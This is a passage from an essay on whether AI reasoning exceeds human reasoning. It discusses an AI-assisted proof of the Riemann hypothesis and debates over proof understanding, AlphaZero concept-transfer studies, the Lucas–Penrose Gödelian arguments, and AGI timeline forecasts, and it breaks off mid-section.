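The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". James Maynard made a similar complaint to the New York Times. Mathematicians had hoped that a proof would give them ideas to use elsewhere. Eugenia Cheng expressed the same disappointment when she compared the proof to a helicopter flight up Everest.

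*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) argues that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. A correct proof may establish something of no interest, or establish it in a way that teaches nobody anything, while a failed proof can introduce a method that works elsewhere. The paper also describes a thought experiment that Yehuda Rav published in 1999, about an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought the oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians invent most of their concepts and methods while looking for proofs.

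On the opposing view, which Weatherall and Wolfson call the Standard View, an ordinary proof is convincing because someone could in principle turn it into a formal one. Jeremy Avigad, who defends this view, writes that "a formal derivation suffices to justify the informal claim". By that standard, Alpöge's code is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, since Avigad also values understanding and they are discussing different uses of a proof. A certificate that the Riemann hypothesis is true would be enough for a mathematician whose theorem assumes it, but it wouldn't supply the ideas to someone who wants a method for the next problem.

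Tao's proposal covers both uses. He describes stages in which people generate a proof, verify it and explain it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and it becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. AI has sped up the first two stages most, so he expects verified but unexplained proofs to pile up. This has already begun. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a team that produced more AI-generated solutions than it could digest and offered them to other researchers willing to do that work.

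Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for "proof digestion". His rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. When he published this in August, he warned that such a proof of a major result might arrive soon, and one did three months later.

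Polished explanations won't necessarily solve the problem. In a human proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows the reader where the difficulty lies. Tao thinks AI can remove these signs and leave a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". Akshay Venkatesh, also a Fields medallist, warns in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians could lose direct experience of understanding.

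### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar dispute 50 years ago. By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by showing that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. Checking the arrangements took over 1,000 hours of computer time, far more work than a person could repeat by hand.

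Thomas Tymoczko argued in a 1979 paper that this proof challenged common assumptions about the kind of knowledge a proof provides, as *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) explains. Mathematicians had expected to be able to survey a proof from beginning to end. Here they had to trust a machine, much as a physicist trusts an instrument, so the theorem rested partly on an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem had to accept a changed idea of proof.

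Most mathematicians did accept Appel and Haken's proof, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier checked all of it with a proof assistant similar to Lean. This supports the view that a certified proof is a proof. But it is not an exact precedent, because Appel and Haken could explain their strategy and why each arrangement mattered. Only the case-by-case checking was too much for people to do by hand. In contrast, even Alpöge was not an expert in some of the main ideas in his proof.

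The mathematician William Thurston, whom Weatherall and Wolfson quote, thought the four-colour theorem was controversial because people wanted to understand the proof, and that doubts about the theorem's truth had little to do with it. A simpler proof from 1997 helped only partly, because it still needed a computer to check 633 arrangements.

Alpöge's proof has been easier to simplify so far. McBurnett reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote it in about 300,000 lines, roughly 1/58 of the original length. Michael Rubinstein directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page explanation, then produced a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University worked with Claude to produce a 73-page account that states which steps are still taken on trust. It is too early to say how well any mathematician understands the argument,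 but these three documents are at least short enough to read.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had prompted a similar debate in September. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Scott Armstrong held that AI had only changed the order, with understanding now coming after the proof. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, asked why anyone should assume that AI would become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. In reply, the essay says it doesn't assume this and proposes only that mathematicians wait for the explanation before they accept a proof.

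Events since then support Gowers and Armstrong. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that researchers who studied OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis found many familiar ideas in it. That hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and rules out zeros with a real part close to 1. Waiting for an explanation is reasonable when awarding credit but not when deciding what is true, because mathematicians would then have had to treat a certified theorem as an open question.

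### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn from a machine that has never explained anything. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero's network nevertheless contains many concepts that human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

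They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's possible activations. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered, and searched for a direction that consistently separated the two. They then filtered the results in two ways:

- **Is it teachable?** They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
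- **Is it new?** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four leading grandmasters (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then tried to learn the surviving concepts, according to the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

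| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All four** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king vulnerable, so White could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange, and still have the better position. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

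The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. In one failure, a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could then try to keep its extra material, while AlphaZero gave more weight to gaining space. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. The later puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped test these possibilities. Schut and colleagues used such a control when they taught the weaker program, but not with people.

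The study is still good evidence that people can learn some of what a machine knows without an explanation in words. Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. On the ability account, a grandmaster who finds the right move in a new position has partly understood the concept, even if nobody can state it. AlphaZero's understanding is also partial, since it can apply the concept but can't explain it.

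### Who has to understand?

Whether Claude understands the Riemann proof depends on which account of understanding is right. Searle's account rules out understanding for any program. On the ability account, Claude probably understands a good deal, because it helped find and shorten the proof. In a better test, experts would ask Claude new questions about the argument, change an assumption, and see whether it could say, without help, which steps fail and how to fix them.

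Whether anyone understands the proof is a fact about people, and it can change while Claude stays the same. If Rubinstein masters every step next year, Claude won't have reasoned any better in November 2026. The complaints from Buzzard and Cheng are therefore good reasons for mathematicians to keep working on the proof, but they aren't evidence that people reason better than Claude.

A machine can exceed people at a particular task without either kind of understanding. AlphaZero beat the best chess programs years before any grandmaster studied its concepts. A claim that a machine exceeds human reasoning in general needs more evidence, because it covers problems no one has tested. KataGo was strong in ordinary games of Go, and those games did not reveal its weakness with rings of stones. A system that can explain, vary, apply and repair its arguments is less likely to have a hidden weakness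 like this.

Human understanding matters more in fields where no program can certify an answer. Hindustan Times points out that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. A doctor who can't follow a model's reasons for a diagnosis has to rely on its record with earlier patients, and those may not have included anyone with the same combination of symptoms.

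## Are there limits in principle to machine or human reasoning?

Searle allowed that a program might give every right answer without understanding any of them, but the Oxford philosopher John Lucas claimed that for any machine there is a truth of arithmetic that it can't produce and a person can recognise. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people can already explain anything that has an explanation, so no machine could exceed them in kind. Benchmark scores can't settle Lucas's claim or Deutsch's, because both are about what is possible in principle.

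### Gödel's theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check whether a proof follows them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel published two theorems in 1931 about consistent formal systems that contain enough arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states them roughly like this:

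- Every such system is incomplete, because its language contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.
- No such system can prove its own consistency.

Gödel's method takes any system F and constructs a statement about whole numbers, G, which amounts to "F cannot prove G". Checking a proof is a calculation, and F contains enough arithmetic to carry it out, so if F proved G, it would also prove that it can prove G. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true.

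Anyone can add G to F as an axiom, and the stronger system then proves G in one line. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't show that some truths are beyond all proof, though people often read it that way. The stronger system has a new Gödel statement that it can't prove, and adding that statement as an axiom only produces another. Some simpler theories can prove or disprove every statement in their own language, including Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication.

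### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from the theorem to a conclusion about minds:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts and follows definite rules. With enough paper, someone could write out its production of arithmetical truths as proofs in a formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and contains arithmetic, the machine can't produce F's Gödel statement as a truth.
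3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, so the person's mind is not that machine.

Engineers could add the missing statement, but they would then have a different machine with a different Gödel statement. Lucas gave the same answer about a machine that keeps adding Gödel statements forever, because a finite rule has to generate them and a person can apply Gödel's method to the system that includes the rule.

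The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. He concluded that the brain does something no computer can simulate, and that explaining it will take new physics.

Even if the argument worked, it would show little about whether humans or machines reason better. Lucas accepted that machines are superior to people in some respects and that the question they cannot answer is rather trivial. He wanted to show only that minds and machines differ. He also allowed that a sufficiently complex artefact might answer Gödel's question correctly, though he would then have called it a mind and not a machine, so his conclusion doesn't rule out building one.

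### Can a person know that the system is consistent?

Step 3 is the weak point, because Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G is true. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) explains that F can prove this conditional too. A person does better than the machine only if they also know that F is consistent.

It can be hard to know whether a formal system is consistent. In 1901 Gottlob Frege thought his formal system for arithmetic was sound. If Gödel's method had existed then, Frege could have constructed the system's Gödel statement, which is true only if the system cannot prove it, and declared it true. A year later Bertrand Russell told him that the system contained a contradiction. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel statement, so Frege would have been wrong.

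Hilary Putnam's review of Penrose's second book, *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose* (1995), explains how a program could match human mathematicians despite the Gödel argument. Mathematicians might be able to see that each rule they knowingly rely on is sound. But the program that generates those rules might be as long as the New York telephone book, and nobody could tell by studying it that it produced only correct proofs. Putnam thinks Lucas confused the everyday claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent with the enormously complicated statement that Gödel's method would produce from such a program. Someone could accept the first without accepting the second, just as they could trust their mother but not a masked woman who happens to be her.

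Putnam raised an earlier form of the consistency objection in conversation with Lucas. Lucas replied that people contradict themselves but treat contradictions as mistakes and get rid of them, whereas a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything. This is a fair description of people, and it shows that they try to be consistent, but it doesn't give them a way to recognise that a particular very long program is consistent.

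Mathematicians' mistakes raise a further problem for the Gödelian argument. Putnam says that a program simulating mathematicians who change their minds would have to be able to revise its answers, and that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such programs. Lucas thought his argument still applied to fallible machines that correct themselves. A simple example favours Putnam. Suppose a program has to work out which computations will run for ever. It starts by labelling them all "for ever", runs them, and withdraws the label from any that stop. It changes each answer at most once, and every answer is eventually right. No program that had to give final answers could get them all right, because the halting problem is undecidable. Nobody can always tell whether one of the program's current answers is final, but mathematicians are in a similar position with their unproved beliefs.

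People may also have blind spots like the machine's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes a sentence that C. H. Whiteley devised in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Anyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. It would be odd to conclude from this that everyone else has a superior kind of mind.

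Feferman's criticism carries extra weight because he shared Penrose's conclusion. He found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but thought the Gödelian argument didn't support this view. His own reason was that mathematicians reach proofs through insight and rules of thumb, rather than by generating every possible proof until one ends in the right statement. This distinguishes mathematicians from the machines in Lucas's argument, but it doesn't distinguish them well from a language model, which doesn't work through every proof in order either. By Alpöge's account, Claude suggested the length of the chain in the Riemann proof, which is the sort of step Feferman had in mind.

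Feferman quotes Gödel's more cautious conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number solutions of equations are absolutely unsolvable. Gödel did not claim to have proved the first option.

### Penrose's answer

Penrose (1996) accepted Feferman's technical corrections but said they left his argument intact. He said he was concerned with what mathematicians can see in principle, once they have corrected their mistakes. He added that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it. But Putnam's objection requires only that real mathematicians revise their beliefs, not that mathematics be unsound, and Penrose wanted physics to explain the brains of real mathematicians.

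Penrose considered an unknowable program far-fetched. He argued that natural selection wouldn't have favored a sophisticated program for advanced mathematics in our ancestors, and that engineers who built one would know the procedures they had used. Language models weaken the second argument. Developers know how they trained a model and have a copy of every weight, yet they can't tell from this which of its mathematical claims are true. The argument from evolution isn't decisive either, since a general ability to learn could have helped people hunt long before it helped them with number theory. Penrose can't assume that a program couldn't have such an ability.

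He put more weight on a new argument that most critics had missed. In outline, a mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose F captures every method of proof available to people. Call this assumption "I am F".
2. Then F must be sound, meaning that it proves only truths, because these are the methods mathematicians trust. If F′ is F with "I am F" added, F′ is sound too.
3. So the Gödel statement of F′ is true, and F′ can't prove it.
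4. But the mathematician has just worked out, from the assumption "I am F", that this statement is true. F′ was supposed to capture all such reasoning, so the assumption is false.

This version doesn't require anyone to study F and see that it is sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought it was much better than the earlier arguments but blamed the contradiction on a different assumption, that mathematicians know with certainty that they are sound. A mathematician who became certain of the sentence "I will never be certain of this sentence" would be wrong. One who knows that they are never wrong can therefore conclude that they will never be certain of it. But that is the sentence itself, so they have just become certain of it. This reasoning doesn't involve programs, so a mind that worked by exotic physics would run into the same contradiction. Chalmers concluded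 that we may be sound but can't be certain of it.

Penrose replied that his argument covers only claims that a particular computation never stops. The paradoxical sentence isn't a claim of that kind, so a mind could consistently trust itself about such computations. The logician Stewart Shapiro doubts that this restriction is enough. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, he writes that the reasoning seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which make its premises inconsistent. He adds that the usual restrictions on those notions either invalidate the reasoning or bring in further assumptions.

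A weaker conclusion survives, and Putnam and Chalmers both more or less accept it: if a program captures all of people's mathematical ability, people can't know with mathematical certainty that the program is sound. Krajewski (2020) similarly concludes that people can't prove their own consistency. This limits how far anyone can certify a mathematical reasoner as a whole, but it doesn't prevent people from building one or checking its proofs one at a time in Lean. The guarantee for the checker con-leche has a similar limit because it assumes that standard set theory is consistent.

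### Deutsch's universal explainers

The astronomer Martin Rees once suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch disagrees in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage quoted in the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He says that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He regards the claim that we lack something automation could never supply as equivalent to believing in the supernatural, because it implies that part of the world has no explanation we could ever grasp.

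He applies the same idea to machines. He guesses that every true AI would be a person, in the sense of a general-purpose explainer, and would arrive in a single jump from something much less powerful. He didn't think better chatbots would lead to it, because he didn't see more convincing imitation of thought as a step towards thinking. He wrote this before language models had solved any open problems in mathematics, and "imitation" now describes their work there poorly.

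Deutsch is right that any ordinary computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and so can a patient person with enough paper. But one can run a program without understanding what it does, and even Searle's critics can accept this about the person who memorises the rulebook. One contributor to the thread says that as a small child he could have learnt every symbol manipulation in an advanced physics calculation, but he would have had no idea why he was doing any of them and couldn't have worked them out again if he forgot them.

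Another contributor points out that Deutsch treats universal explanation as more than universal computation. His case then depends on the claim that a limit on the kinds of things people can explain would be supernatural. That claim doesn't follow, because chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory and there is nothing supernatural about it. Deutsch can reply that people made a jump that chimpanzees didn't, but he needs evidence that the jump lets people explain everything. The success of science shows that people can explain a great deal, but not that they can explain everything, because they can't list the ideas they are unable to have.

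The Dwarkesh Podcast raised a more practical objection to Deutsch. In an American survey, between 21% and 24% of adults had such weak literacy that they couldn't do tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip, so it is doubtful that they could all explain quantum computing. A defender of Deutsch can reply that they could in principle, with enough time, help and interest. But the claim is then about an idealised person, much as Penrose's argument is about an idealised mathematician, and it is little evidence of what actual people can understand.

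### McGinn's closed truths and Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that every type of mind can form some concepts and not others. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand the theory. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and people can grasp things that a monkey can't, so there is no reason to think that people can grasp everything. McGinn's main example was how the brain produces consciousness. Looking inward shows us our experience but not the brain, and studying the brain shows us its physical properties but not what links them to experience. He thought the link was natural but that people couldn't form the concepts needed to understand it.

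McGinn has the stronger general argument, because it shows that a truth can be natural and still be beyond human understanding. But it is very hard to show that any particular truth is. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars, and about 25 years later Kirchhoff and Bunsen worked out how to determine it from their light. Comte was wrong about what evidence people could get, not about what concepts they could form, but a puzzle that can't be solved with human concepts would look much the same to us as one that nobody has solved yet.

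In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine might exceed people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer. The 60 or so copies of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis in August were a modest step towards the second form, though they didn't prove the hypothesis. Deutsch's view allows the first two forms, but allows the third only if superior quality can be reduced to speed and memory.

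Bostrom also distinguished what each form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly. A fast mind could use its extra time to design a cleverer one, so he thought all three forms could eventually achieve the same things. This brings him closer to Deutsch than the word "quality" suggests, because people could achieve those things too if they can build such a machine. But they wouldn't necessarily understand what the machine understands.

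### When more speed becomes a difference in kind

A mind that ran a million times faster than a human's would do 1,000 years of thinking in less than nine hours. It might have the same reach as a person, in Deutsch's sense, but it would beat the person at any task with a deadline.

Memory is more interesting, because understanding an argument often requires holding several parts of it in mind at once. Reading the 17 million lines of the original Riemann proof at five seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take more than eight years, and by the end the reader would have forgotten most of it. Written notes would help them check each step but not necessarily see why the whole proof works. Sernau and his colleagues produced a version of about 300,000 lines, which would take 52 days to read at the same speed. So the original proof was beyond people partly because of its size, and shortening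 it made it easier for them to understand. Deutsch's optimism seems justified in this case.

Not every proof can be shortened this way. In a fixed formal system, no rule that a computer could follow will give a maximum length for every theorem's shortest proof from the length of the theorem. Otherwise a program could search all the proofs up to that length and determine whether any given statement was a theorem, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed to be impossible. Some short theorems therefore have no proof short enough for anyone to read. A larger machine could get through some of these proofs, but infinitely many would be too long for that machine too. New axioms can shorten some of them, but somebody needs a reason to believe the axioms.

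A difference in speed and memory between machines and people amounts to a difference in kind when a subject can't be divided into parts that a person can understand and put back together. Nobody knows how much of science is like that. The question matters a lot to people who want to understand the results, but it may not matter to those comparing performance, since a machine can outperform people just by being faster.

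### Limits that bind both

Some limits apply to every reasoner. Imagine a sealed lock with n switches, each up or down, that opens for only one combination. There are 2ⁿ combinations, and with no clues there is nothing to do but try them. This table shows how long it takes to try them all:

| Who is trying | 20 switches | 50 switches | 60 switches | 100 switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, one per second | 12 days | 36 million years | 37 billion years | 4 × 10²² years |
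| A computer, a billion per second | 0.001 seconds | 13 days | 37 years | 40 trillion years |
| A computer 1,000 times faster | 0.000001 seconds | 19 minutes | 13 days | 40 billion years |

A thousandfold speed-up lets the computer handle 60 switches in about the time it used to need for 50, because ten more switches multiply the number of combinations by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Each further thousandfold speed-up adds only about ten more switches. A quantum computer could search the combinations of n switches in roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which would double the number of switches it could handle, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially.

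The obstacle is far above the human level, though. A person gets stuck at about 20 switches and the faster computer at about 60. Most problems also have more structure than a sealed lock, and a reasoner who finds it can avoid the search. Computers have checked trillions of zeros of the zeta function without settling the Riemann hypothesis, but a proof would cover all the zeros at once. A shortcut like that can be worth more than any increase in speed. Nobody has proved how often shortcuts exist. One of the Clay Institute's unsolved problems, P versus NP, asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, and most experts think it isn't. The limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass is much less serious, because the model can get around it by writing out steps.

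Experiments impose a different delay. If a project needs R years of thinking and W years of waiting for results, and a machine thinks s times as fast, the project takes:

T = W + R/s

If a project takes two years of thinking and three years of waiting, making the thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total from five years to three years and 18 hours. Even faster thinking could save at most those 18 hours. A better reasoner could still shorten the wait by choosing more informative experiments, running several at once or noticing that old data already contain the answer. But directly measuring how many patients survive for five years after a new treatment takes five years.

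The same arithmetic that applies to the lock also limits prediction. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future. If they doubled every two days, measuring everything 1,000 times more accurately would extend a forecast by only about 20 days, the time it takes an error to double ten times. Forecasts of the real atmosphere are even harder to extend because the smallest errors grow fastest, and meteorologists commonly put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. Someone who only looks at the sky struggles to predict even tomorrow's weather, so here too there is a lot of room for machines to outperform unaided humans.

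None of these limits depends on anything specific to people. Human speed and memory reflect the history of one species, whose brain runs on about 20 watts and has to be small enough at birth to fit through the birth canal. It would be a remarkable coincidence if no possible reasoner could do better than such a brain.

In some tasks, however, people already perform almost as well as possible. No machine will beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, since either player can force a draw. Forecasting may be partly like this. If the available evidence supports a probability of exactly 70%, no forecaster can expect a better Brier score than 0.21. A tie between AI systems and superforecasters might therefore mean that both have used nearly all the information in the evidence, or that both have missed something. A system that found new evidence and could justifiably raise its forecast to 95%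 would have an expected score of about 0.05.

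## When do forecasters expect machines to exceed human reasoning in general?

No known limit keeps machines at the human level, so forecasters disagree mostly about when machines will pass it. Their dates range from 2027 to 2116. Some of this range reflects disagreement about AI, and some comes from the wording of the questions.

### What the dates refer to

The forecasts below come from four sources. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its latest forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a regular panel. The AI Impacts figures are from its 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences.

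| Forecasters | When they answered | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 |
| Metaculus users | By July 2026 | A "weakly general" AI passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | By July 2026 | A "general" AI passes four harder tests | October 2032 |
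| The institute's AI experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

The dates in the last two rows are 69 years apart, which is hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that the researchers may have been thinking of jobs that people would keep anyway, such as priest, or may not have thought carefully about the questions. It adds that being good at AI research doesn't make someone good at forecasting it.

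Metaculus asks forecasters about specific feats. To count as weakly general, a system has to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well in the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and learn to explore the whole of an old video game. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT papers, which is difficult for a model trained on much of the internet, however good it is at mathematics. The harder question also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car, so its later date partly reflects expectations about robotics.

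Of these definitions, the institute's definition of AGI is the closest to exceeding people at cognitive work in general. It requires an AI system on the market to outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the median date if that happens was 2050. Together, these answers imply a chance of AGI of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047.

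The AI Futures milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, covers one field. It also compares AIs working alone with people working alone, so people could still be contributing useful ideas when it arrives. The group has a separate milestone for AI that can automate all white-collar work. Its forecasters put the chance of reaching that before 2028 at 35% to 65%, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The institute's definition of AGI is similar, but its experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. Wording can't explain a gap that large, but timing may explain part of it, since the experts answered before GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's mathematical results.

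### Revisions in 2026

The AI Futures forecasters have changed their dates several times this year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough to lower the 80% time horizon he thought this would take from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that extrapolating from time horizons has a huge weakness, because nobody knows which horizon would be long enough to replace engineers, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds engineers up.

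Lifland and Kokotajlo made the biggest change to their forecasts on 10 November, ten days before the Riemann proof. Lifland had expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Both now expect it in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. Their main reason was a METR investigation inside Anthropic, which estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which fits 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

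Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg of Google DeepMind raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after the November results. He may be using a lower standard for AGI than the institute's panel. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

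*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracked individual forecasters and found that they mostly moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. Their predictions seem to depend heavily on how impressive the latest models are, so the current dates could easily move again.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

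Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI in mathematics. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, and this happened about a year later.

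Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" for the Riemann hypothesis 35 days before Alpöge announced the proof. A week before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was still 2035, although Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date.

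One surprise doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The 2.3% and 10% forecasts both depended on how quickly AI got better at mathematics, so the chance of both events happening was higher than the 1 in 430 or so it would have been if they were independent. People also remember surprises more than forecasts that went as expected.

The underestimates extend beyond mathematics. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. In the institute's spring survey, the median expert expected the longest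 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

Other forecasts proved too early. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
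- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

The ledger selects the most prominent predictions, so its success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. But more careful forecasts have also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the measures in their scenario had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

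Most of the underestimates are about tasks with a definite score, while three of the ledger's four misses are about whole jobs or AI's general ability. The fourth, Amodei's, is about code, which a computer can test. A job includes work that no benchmark covers, and employers take time to reorganise around a new tool. The surprises in mathematics are therefore a good reason to expect earlier dates for other work that a program can check, but a weaker reason to bring forward the panel's date of 2050.

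Forecasters can also overcorrect. Within about a week of the Riemann announcement, the probability on prediction markets that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Even Mowshowitz, who expects fast progress, thought this was an overreaction.

### Four routes beyond the human level

*From AGI to ASI* is about what happens after machines reach the human level. Genewein and colleagues set a high bar for superintelligence. It should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They describe four routes to it, which AI could follow simultaneously:

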